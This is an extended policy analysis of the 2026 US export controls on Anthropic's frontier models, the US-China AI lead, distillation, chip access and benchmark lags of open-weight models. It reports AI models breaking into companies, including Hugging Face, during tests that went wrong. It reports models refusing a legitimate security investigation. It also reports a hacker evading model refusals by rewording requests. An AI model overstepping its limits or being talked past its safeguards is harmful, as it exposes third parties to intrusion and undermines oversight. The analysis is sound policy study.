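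That same month, the security journalist Uren made a broader case against such orders in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He described a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten policy violations, and the hacker got round those by rewording the requests. Uren thought the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on local hardware. He concluded that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better security.

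This is persuasive for routine hacking, but less so for discovering and exploiting flaws, the ability that worried the administration. Uren himself cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, released about two months after Opus 4.5, competed well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

### The House letter and the return of the models

On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The fifth begins, "Is the capability of concern unique to any specific developer or model?" The members also ask there whether other public models, including open-weight models that remain unrestricted, have the same or a similar capability, and whether the department has tested all models against the same standard. If it has, they ask for the results.

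This question is broader than the old test of foreign availability because it includes American models. It also suits the purpose better, since foreign spies could use a competitor's model from any country. The members also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They wanted answers by June 26.

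On that day Lutnick relaxed part of the order in a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The stronger model came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it.

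Also on June 26, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, offered it first to what it called a "small group of trusted partners". Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. This was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received, but the effect on the public was similar. Officials evidently thought a second developer's model called for caution, two weeks after they had singled out Anthropic's. That is some evidence that more than one company had the worrying capability. It is weaker evidence that foreigners could get it, because both companies are American and did as the government wanted.

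Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says a licence is "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 began returning to users on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days, far less time than a foreign availability assessment could have taken.

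Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to giving an official answer when he testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for such evaluation. He also said that an "is informed" letter did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

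Kessler confirmed in testimony that the government made some assessment of its own, but did not say whether the assessors tested GPT-5.5 or Kimi alongside Fable. Commerce does not appear to have answered the fifth question in public. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. Developers might therefore feel pressure to take part in the review, even though it is voluntary under the order.

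### Whether restrictions push users to Chinese models

On August 3 five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the effect on American companies. They accepted that there may have been real security concerns but objected to secret and unpredictable decisions (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They argued that customers who can lose a model overnight will plan around that risk, and that many will turn to Chinese models that are cheap, easy to deploy and rapidly improving. They asked the administration for its assessment of whether its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI could have this effect.

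The reasoning is plausible, but the senators' evidence for it is thin. They report that the share price of one Chinese laboratory, already on an American export blacklist, roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. That reflects investors' expectations, or perhaps just excitement, and doesn't measure how many customers switched. Their other example is a company that OpenAI's models broke into during a test that went wrong. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones kept refusing to help. This shows that a Chinese model was good enough for serious security work, but the obstacle was the American models' safeguards, not an export control.

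Customers will switch only if Chinese models are good enough for their work. Chinese models could well be good enough for ordinary programming and office work but still clearly worse at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A control would then lose American companies business but still keep something valuable from a foreign intelligence service. If Chinese models are close to American ones in both areas, American companies would lose business for very little gain in security. To tell which is true, Commerce would have to compare the models on the specific ability it fears, as the House members asked it to do.

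## The case that the lead is real and can be protected

Controls like the June order are worthwhile only if the United States has a lead and can protect it. Several researchers and companies think both are true, but they want to protect the lead for different reasons. Some mainly want to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals, and others mainly want American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so an argument that works for one aim can fail for the other.

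### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of the case in 2023. They argued that training a frontier model costs far more than using one, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In a summary of their paper, they therefore called non-proliferation "essential for safety, but difficult to achieve".

Anderljung and colleagues did not expect to stop the spread of AI capabilities permanently. They observed that even when a developer kept a model's weights private, others commonly matched or beat its results within one or two years. But dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer might discover them only after publishing the weights. They suggested holding back potentially dangerous models until developers could show that releasing them was safe, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software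 flaw until the affected company has a patch. Some of the paper's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the summary concedes that readers may reasonably suspect a bias towards those companies' interests.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a three-part non-proliferation programme. "Compute security" means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the buyer still had the chips. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country. "Information security" means guarding weights and research ideas. "AI security" covers safeguards on models the public can use, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and checking the identity of customers who want help with hazardous biology.

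The case for tracking chips rests on a comparison with enriched uranium and on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. The correlation is good evidence that the best models need the most chips, but weaker evidence that chip controls can stop terrorists, who need only a model that is good enough at a particular task.

Hendrycks and colleagues make modest claims for their programme. They call security that could keep out a superpower's spies "implausible", partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They want enough security to stop terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, along with an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They describe non-proliferation as a way to gain time to strengthen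 infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, which is the weak form of the scarcity premise.

The agreement on virology models would need China's support, since Chinese companies publish many capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree, because terrorists threaten it too and the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But a single developer that refused could defeat the agreement by publishing one such model.

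### Staying ahead of China

The fullest recent argument for protecting a national lead is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. Anthropic wants democracies to reach the most powerful AI before the Chinese Communist Party does. That is a political judgement, but the rest of its case depends on claims that evidence could refute.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
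| Frontier training takes chips, money and know-how that few developers have | Empirical | A developer with far fewer chips trains a leading model without using the leaders' outputs |
| Chinese developers keep up by copying American models and by smuggling or renting American chips | Empirical | A Chinese developer that does neither stays within a few months of the leaders |
| Governments and companies can restrict both | Partly empirical, partly a matter of political will | Well-funded enforcement runs for a year or two and barely reduces either |
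| The lag will then hold or grow | Forecast | Both supplies shrink sharply and the lag doesn't grow |
| A lead compounds once AI speeds up AI research | Forecast | AI does most of the leaders' research, and followers without those models fall no further behind |

There is good evidence that the necessary chips are scarce. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation treaty for chips. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. China's own production is small. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

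Belfield also says the case for controlling chips would weaken if adding compute stopped reliably improving models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to train one model across many scattered sites.

### Why cheaper training might not matter

In January 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the roughly $6 million DeepSeek reported spending to train its V3 model was about what anyone should have expected. He was replying to the many people who thought the figure meant algorithms had become so efficient that chip controls were pointless. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

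Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year. He also judged DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, roughly as if it had been trained with half their compute. Together, these estimates imply an expected training cost about one-eighth of theirs, and he thought V3 cost at least that much. The $6 million covered only the training of V3. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced chips, which would have cost about $1 billion.

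Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a better model, rather than buying fewer chips. An efficiency gain that DeepSeek publishes also helps American companies, which have more chips to use it on. This is a strong argument if the aim is to stay ahead, but it doesn't show how to prevent others from getting last year's capability.

Amodei's explanation of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, has held up less well. He argued that training models to reason was so new that even $1 million spent on it brought large gains, so several companies could afford to make a good reasoning model. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this training. Sixteen months later, Anthropic still put the American lead at "at least several months", and blamed Chinese developers' access to American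 chips and models for the lead being that small.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers

American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies also get smuggled chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

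Amodei argued that smuggling could never supply the millions of chips needed for the most powerful AI, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. That may still be true, but a company that rents chips legally doesn't need to hide its deals, so it can rent as many as it can pay for.

The other workaround is distillation. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on June 10, 2026, it accused operators it linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its model Claude. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic told the senators that distillation was helping China approach the capabilities of Mythos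 Preview. The number of accounts indicates the scale of the attempt but does not measure how much capability the operators gained.

Anthropic wrote that distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" (Quartz, 2026). It asked for tighter export controls on chips and for penalties on developers caught distilling without permission. In its May paper, it had also asked Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal and to help American developers share information about it. Export controls would also make distillation harder, because distilling a model on a large scale takes many chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures, so its account of why competitors are close needs independent support.

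### Whether the restrictions can work

Congress is close to tightening the chip controls. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains what each would do. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to export rules. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track their advanced chips and report suspected diversion. The Match Act would press allies to limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.

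None of the three directly regulates renting, which is how Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models. The Remote Access Security Act would, but it isn't in the group that Eastland describes. The Commerce Department has taken an indirect approach. On November 17, according to The Standard, it announced restrictions on sending advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This could limit how much new capacity Chinese companies can rent there, but it won't remove the chips already in data centres there.

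Distillation looks harder to stop. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, yet resellers provide it through networks of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic bans one account another replaces it. Anthropic told the senators that Alibaba's campaign had continued after a public White House warning in April. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A developer could prevent distillation by not selling its best model, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next one. Limiting distillation might still be enough if it made copying slower and more expensive.

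### How long a lead the controls could produce

Anthropic thinks that closing both workarounds could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't show how it arrived at this figure, but we can check it roughly. A study it cites estimates that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year. If so, a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 21 months (solving 4ᵗ = 11 gives *t* ≈ 1.7 years).

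On the same assumptions, a lag of six months would mean that the follower had half the leader's compute. The gap in domestically made chips is far larger than that, so something else must be helping Chinese developers keep up. The two workarounds Anthropic describes could explain it, but so could a follower concentrating its chips on one model or learning from published research which expensive experiments to skip. The calculation ignores these last two possibilities and any growth in the follower's chip supply, all of which would shorten the lag. A slower fall in costs would lengthen it. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the lag depends mostly on access to chips and American models.

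Even a lead of a few months can be useful. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

### Leicht's argument that access is narrowing

The best American models may become harder to get for customers in friendly countries too. In *Cut Off*, written after Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that access to frontier AI will be "scarce and selective". One reason is that developers worry about misuse and can't easily recover their research costs if competitors distil each model within six months. Another is that the American government may want to use new models first, or trade access for concessions from other countries.

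Leicht's third reason is the shortage of chips. Microsoft can sell another software licence at almost no cost, but an AI company needs computing capacity for every answer its model gives. When capacity runs short, serving one customer means turning away another. Leicht rejects the common reply that AI keeps getting cheaper, because he expects Mythos's successor to cost more than Mythos did, even if Mythos-level ability becomes cheap next year. Anyone competing with a business rival or defending against a hacker may need the successor.

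Leicht doesn't want this to happen, and recommends building more data centres and improving defences so that developers have less reason to restrict their models. Events since have partly supported his prediction. OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, but the public began to regain access to Fable 5 less than three weeks after the June order. Leicht expects most new models to reach everyone within a few months, although many users won't be able to afford to use them much.

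### Whether a short lead compounds

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI takes over AI research. Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI, though he called this only a possibility. Anthropic's version of the argument also depends on chips. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it do more with its chips. This cycle speeds up as AI models do more of the research.

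Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extreme case, "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research without people. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its research speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old rate. If the follower then speeds up equally, it remains six months behind, but the difference in ability is much greater than before. The six-month lag grows only if something stops the follower from speeding up as much, and Anthropic expects a shortage of chips to do that.

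Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research, so a company that sells access to its best model might also give followers some of its research advantage. It could keep the model for internal use, but it would again lose revenue. The leader's research might also speed up much less than tenfold if its AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

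Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such a lead could last for years or indefinitely, but they advise against pursuing it. They think people would probably lose control of recursive self-improvement at full speed, and a rival country would sabotage the project before it was finished. Anthropic favours building the lead and thinks it would help safety, because it expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

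## The case that any lead is short

Helen Toner and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor both want governments to prepare for dangerous AI abilities to become widely available, but for different reasons. Toner accepts that the leading developers may stay ahead, but argues that others will soon be able to match cheaply what today's leading models can do. Kapoor doubts that restrictions can keep followers more than a few months behind even the newest models. If Chinese developers fell years behind the frontier, that would undermine Kapoor's argument but not Toner's.

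### Two costs that move in opposite directions

In a 2025 reply to the non-proliferation plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner distinguished between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed level of capability. Her reason was that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A policy aimed at the frontier therefore needs to cover only the few developers who can pay the rising cost, but one aimed at a fixed capability has to cover more people each year.

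Toner is therefore pessimistic about using location checks in chips to stop terrorists, but thinks similar features might help verify a US-China agreement on advanced AI. As in her comparison with uranium, stopping terrorists would mean watching more and more people, which she considers a threat to freedom and a waste of effort.

One reply is that the frontier still matters because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against weaker ones. Toner thinks this is partly right. A newer model might find software flaws that an older one can exploit, or help develop a vaccine against a virus an older one helped design. But someone still has to install the fix or manufacture the vaccine, and some useful defences, such as stockpiling protective equipment, hardly involve AI.

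Governments and companies can lengthen the adaptation buffer with limited restrictions, which delay a capability's wide availability, and with better forecasts, which let people start preparing sooner. Toner approves of the existing pattern in which developers keep new models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. On forecasting, she praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

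Restricting a model for six months is somewhat more useful to a government than six months of warning before the model is built, provided that defenders can use the restricted model. Either gives the government time to order vaccines or replace old control systems, but it can't scan its software with the model until the model exists.

Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI, so it gives no reason to stop tracking the frontier. It also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are. Adaptation could also fail against misuse. Toner writes that she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval. Even one threat could do huge damage if critical infrastructure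 proved too hard to fix, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Kapoor's five reasons

In June 2026 Kapoor gave five reasons to doubt the claim that Chinese developers keep up only by distilling American models, and would fall behind if American companies cut them off. Anthropic had recently made a similar claim in its letter to two senators. Some of Kapoor's reasons are things that have already happened, and others are predictions.

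American companies already try to prevent distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. Kapoor observes that the gap between closed and open models hasn't grown as a result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the gap in hacking ability has even narrowed. But Chinese developers have been getting around the restrictions with resellers and fraudulent accounts. So the evidence so far shows that restrictions do little when they are easy to evade, and we don't yet know how well they would work if they were harder to evade.

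Kapoor also thinks American observers give Chinese researchers too little credit, and he has good support. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits DeepSeek with notable inventions, including a method that cuts the memory a model needs when it runs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and said distillation was probably not the main reason they keep up. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* mentions recent Chinese models so large that many outsiders doubted Chinese hardware could train them, though it attributes part of that progress to distillation.

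Kapoor also predicts that blocking distillation might push Chinese developers to invent more. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of chips encourages risky experiments that might save a lot of compute. But it points out that testing ideas takes compute, and that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Competitors also learn from a breakthrough what is worth attempting. Kapoor compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. In AI, Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although a full open equivalent took about two years. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

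Kapoor expects this pattern of past successes to continue, but that is a forecast. A follower who knows the goal still has to work out a method and train a model, which might take another three months while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could avoid most of that experimental work if watching the leaders were enough.

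Some improvements, such as better scaffolds and fine-tuning, need no large training run. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Niels Provos, a security researcher, put a scaffold around two commercially available Anthropic models and replicated findings from Mythos. This is evidence that scaffolds help, but not that they narrow the gap, because the leaders can use better scaffolds too.

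For a fixed capability, though, the gap doesn't matter. Kapoor expects people to keep improving scaffolds for years, including specialised ones for cyberattacks. Even if governments banned every new open-weight model, the models people have already downloaded could become better at hacking. This prediction is plausible, and Toner feared the same danger for her own strategy. It may be the strongest of the five reasons, since no restriction on future models would address it.

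Kapoor's main argument is that there is no "secret sauce". He thinks the main training techniques are well understood, and that a company's job advertisements reveal much of what it plans to do. Toner's testimony suggests a weaker claim, that companies do have secrets, some only a sentence long, but researchers take them to their next employer.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how far training compute, progress shared across the field and each developer's own know-how explained models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The study covered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

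This supports Kapoor's premise but undermines his conclusion. If the leaders have no special recipe, their advantage is compute. Mertens and colleagues think developers without enough compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier, which strongly supports the case for chip controls.

Know-how matters much more for smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. It also helped the main developers cut the compute needed for a modest fixed score about fiftyfold, much as one would expect from Toner's argument. Some of this know-how may be distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of a "teacher" model as part of a developer's technology.

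Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't catch up completely, but Kapoor's argument doesn't require it to. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a tenfold shortage alone would mean a lag of about 20 months. If borrowed ideas and distilled data also let the follower reach that capability with a fifth of the compute, the remaining shortage would be twofold and the lag would be six months.

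The more of that fivefold saving came from distillation, the more the lag would grow if distillation stopped. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, but considers distillation the most convincing explanation it examined for how developers short of compute might keep up. Toner thinks several other factors matter at least as much. Kapoor's five reasons make it likely that followers would keep making progress without the outputs of American models, but they don't show that the lag would still be only a few months.

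### Whether a few months are enough

Kapoor, who expects any lead to last only months, concludes that governments should use that time to strengthen defences, mainly by giving defenders broad access to capable AI. He reasons that a model capable of cyberattacks is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. Uren reached much the same conclusion that month. But even a short delay has value, because a few months might be enough to fix the most important software.

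The best evidence for this comes from Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) reports that a single release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla reasons that attackers used to benefit from flaws that a patient expert could find but automated tools could not. If a model can easily find them all, defenders can eventually fix them all, because "the defects are finite". An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos had found in Firefox, so Mozilla doubts that later models will find entirely new kinds.

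Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Few software projects are as well placed to do that as Firefox. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders early access to Mythos, also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, well within a buffer of several months. But by May 22, about six weeks after the programme began, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

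The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Comparing those two totals understates the share that maintainers fixed, because most of the findings had never reached them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, maintainers had received another 4,866 findings that the ledger did not mark as fixed, so about 4% of the findings sent to them were marked as fixed.

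That figure is uncertain. Garrity found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September while its ledger listed 202. Some reports also needed no fix. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. But doubling the number of fixes would still leave more than nine in ten reports open after seven months.

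Companies patched their own code much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to not having to wait for volunteers. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so this lends some support to Kapoor's case for broad access.

Users also have to install the patches. Aspen Digital reports that attackers now first exploit a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, on average. The median time to completely fix flaws on the American government's list of those known to be under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Georgetown research centre that Toner runs, says in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that operators of critical infrastructure find patching especially difficult.

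In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) liken restricting access to frontier models to a Covid lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few vulnerable old people took them, so many died when the restrictions ended. To avoid similar harm in software when access to the models widens, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that a hospital or water company can run, and fund engineers to install them.

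Restrictions can get in the way of this work. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) suggests they could draw money and political attention away from better security. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that good defensive tools will come from thousands of company engineers, students and hobbyists, who need the best models to build them. Saxe also wrote in June that AI had brought no surge in successful attacks, because attackers could already break into most networks. That is weak evidence about later months. In July, according to Aspen Digital, a security company reported what it judged to be the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish.

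Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* suggests that limits on access are probably why the most capable models have so far mostly helped security. If so, a lead of months is useful, but only while attackers lack an equally capable model. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, expects an open-weight model to match Mythos soon, and points out that a ban in the United States alone would not stop criminals from using one released in China.

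Biological threats are harder to handle, whether by restricting models or by building defences. In a July statement from Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. A few months' delay would not give enough time to prepare, and a resilience programme that began only when the model appeared would also be too late. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that China would have to take part. Without an agreement on such tests, Toner's advice to forecast dangerous abilities early is more useful than a short restriction, because a government can stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA years before anyone builds a dangerous model.

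## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

In most measurements since late 2025, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to ten months. The shortest lags come from tests with public questions, and the longest from tests with private ones. Estimates for hacking range from four to seven months.

Some of these measurements compare Chinese models with American ones instead of open models with closed ones. The results are similar, because Chinese companies have released most of the best open-weight models.

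### How to calculate a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into a single score. It counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because no better open-weight model had come out and Raschka was still counting from September 1.

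The lag therefore drops when a strong open-weight model comes out and climbs until the next one does. The 64-day figure is more useful for estimating an adaptation buffer, because it measures how long that level of performance was available only from a closed model. The 93-day figure measures how old the best freely available level of performance had become.

Neither figure measures how much better the leading model is. By December 3 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368. If it had scored 500 instead, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind.

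Small differences in score can also change the lag a lot, because closed models improve in steps. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi. But a closed model first reached 323 on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, so Ergo was 177 days behind on December 3.

### General ability

Using its own index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months.

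That is weak evidence that the gap grew. The earlier estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later one, and Epoch AI had changed its method. In 2025, it measured the time between the closed and open models that reached each score. In 2026, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the daily gaps. This average includes the way the gap grows until a better open-weight model is released, which the older method leaves out.

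The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found a lag of four months when it counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed one was "not significantly better". Because index scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and the open-weight model had to beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

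This also helps explain why Epoch AI reported that the gap had once disappeared. In 2024 it rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B as level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raschka uses a different index and a stricter rule, and puts the Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that they trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

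If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. (A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' rate, and open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month.) That seems doubtful if open models improve partly by learning from closed ones, because they would have less to learn as they got closer. Mozilla's chart has a more cautious caption, "the gap resets every release cycle". In July Mozilla had put the performance gap at 3%, but converting that into months requires knowing how fast the leading models were improving.

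*How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models currently trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The paper uses results from 17 benchmarks. On most of them, it sets a threshold every five percentage points and measures how long after the first closed model an open one crossed it. For example, an early version of o1 crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. The estimates are based on about 110 such comparisons, and counting only Chinese open-weight models makes little difference.

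The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a long lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results by adapting item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model answers correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model should get a question right half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results.

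V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, it scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, released the day before it, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for the next leading open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

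### Hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, breaking into websites and solving problems in cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do the easiest tasks, while eight of the tasks usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the closed model Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

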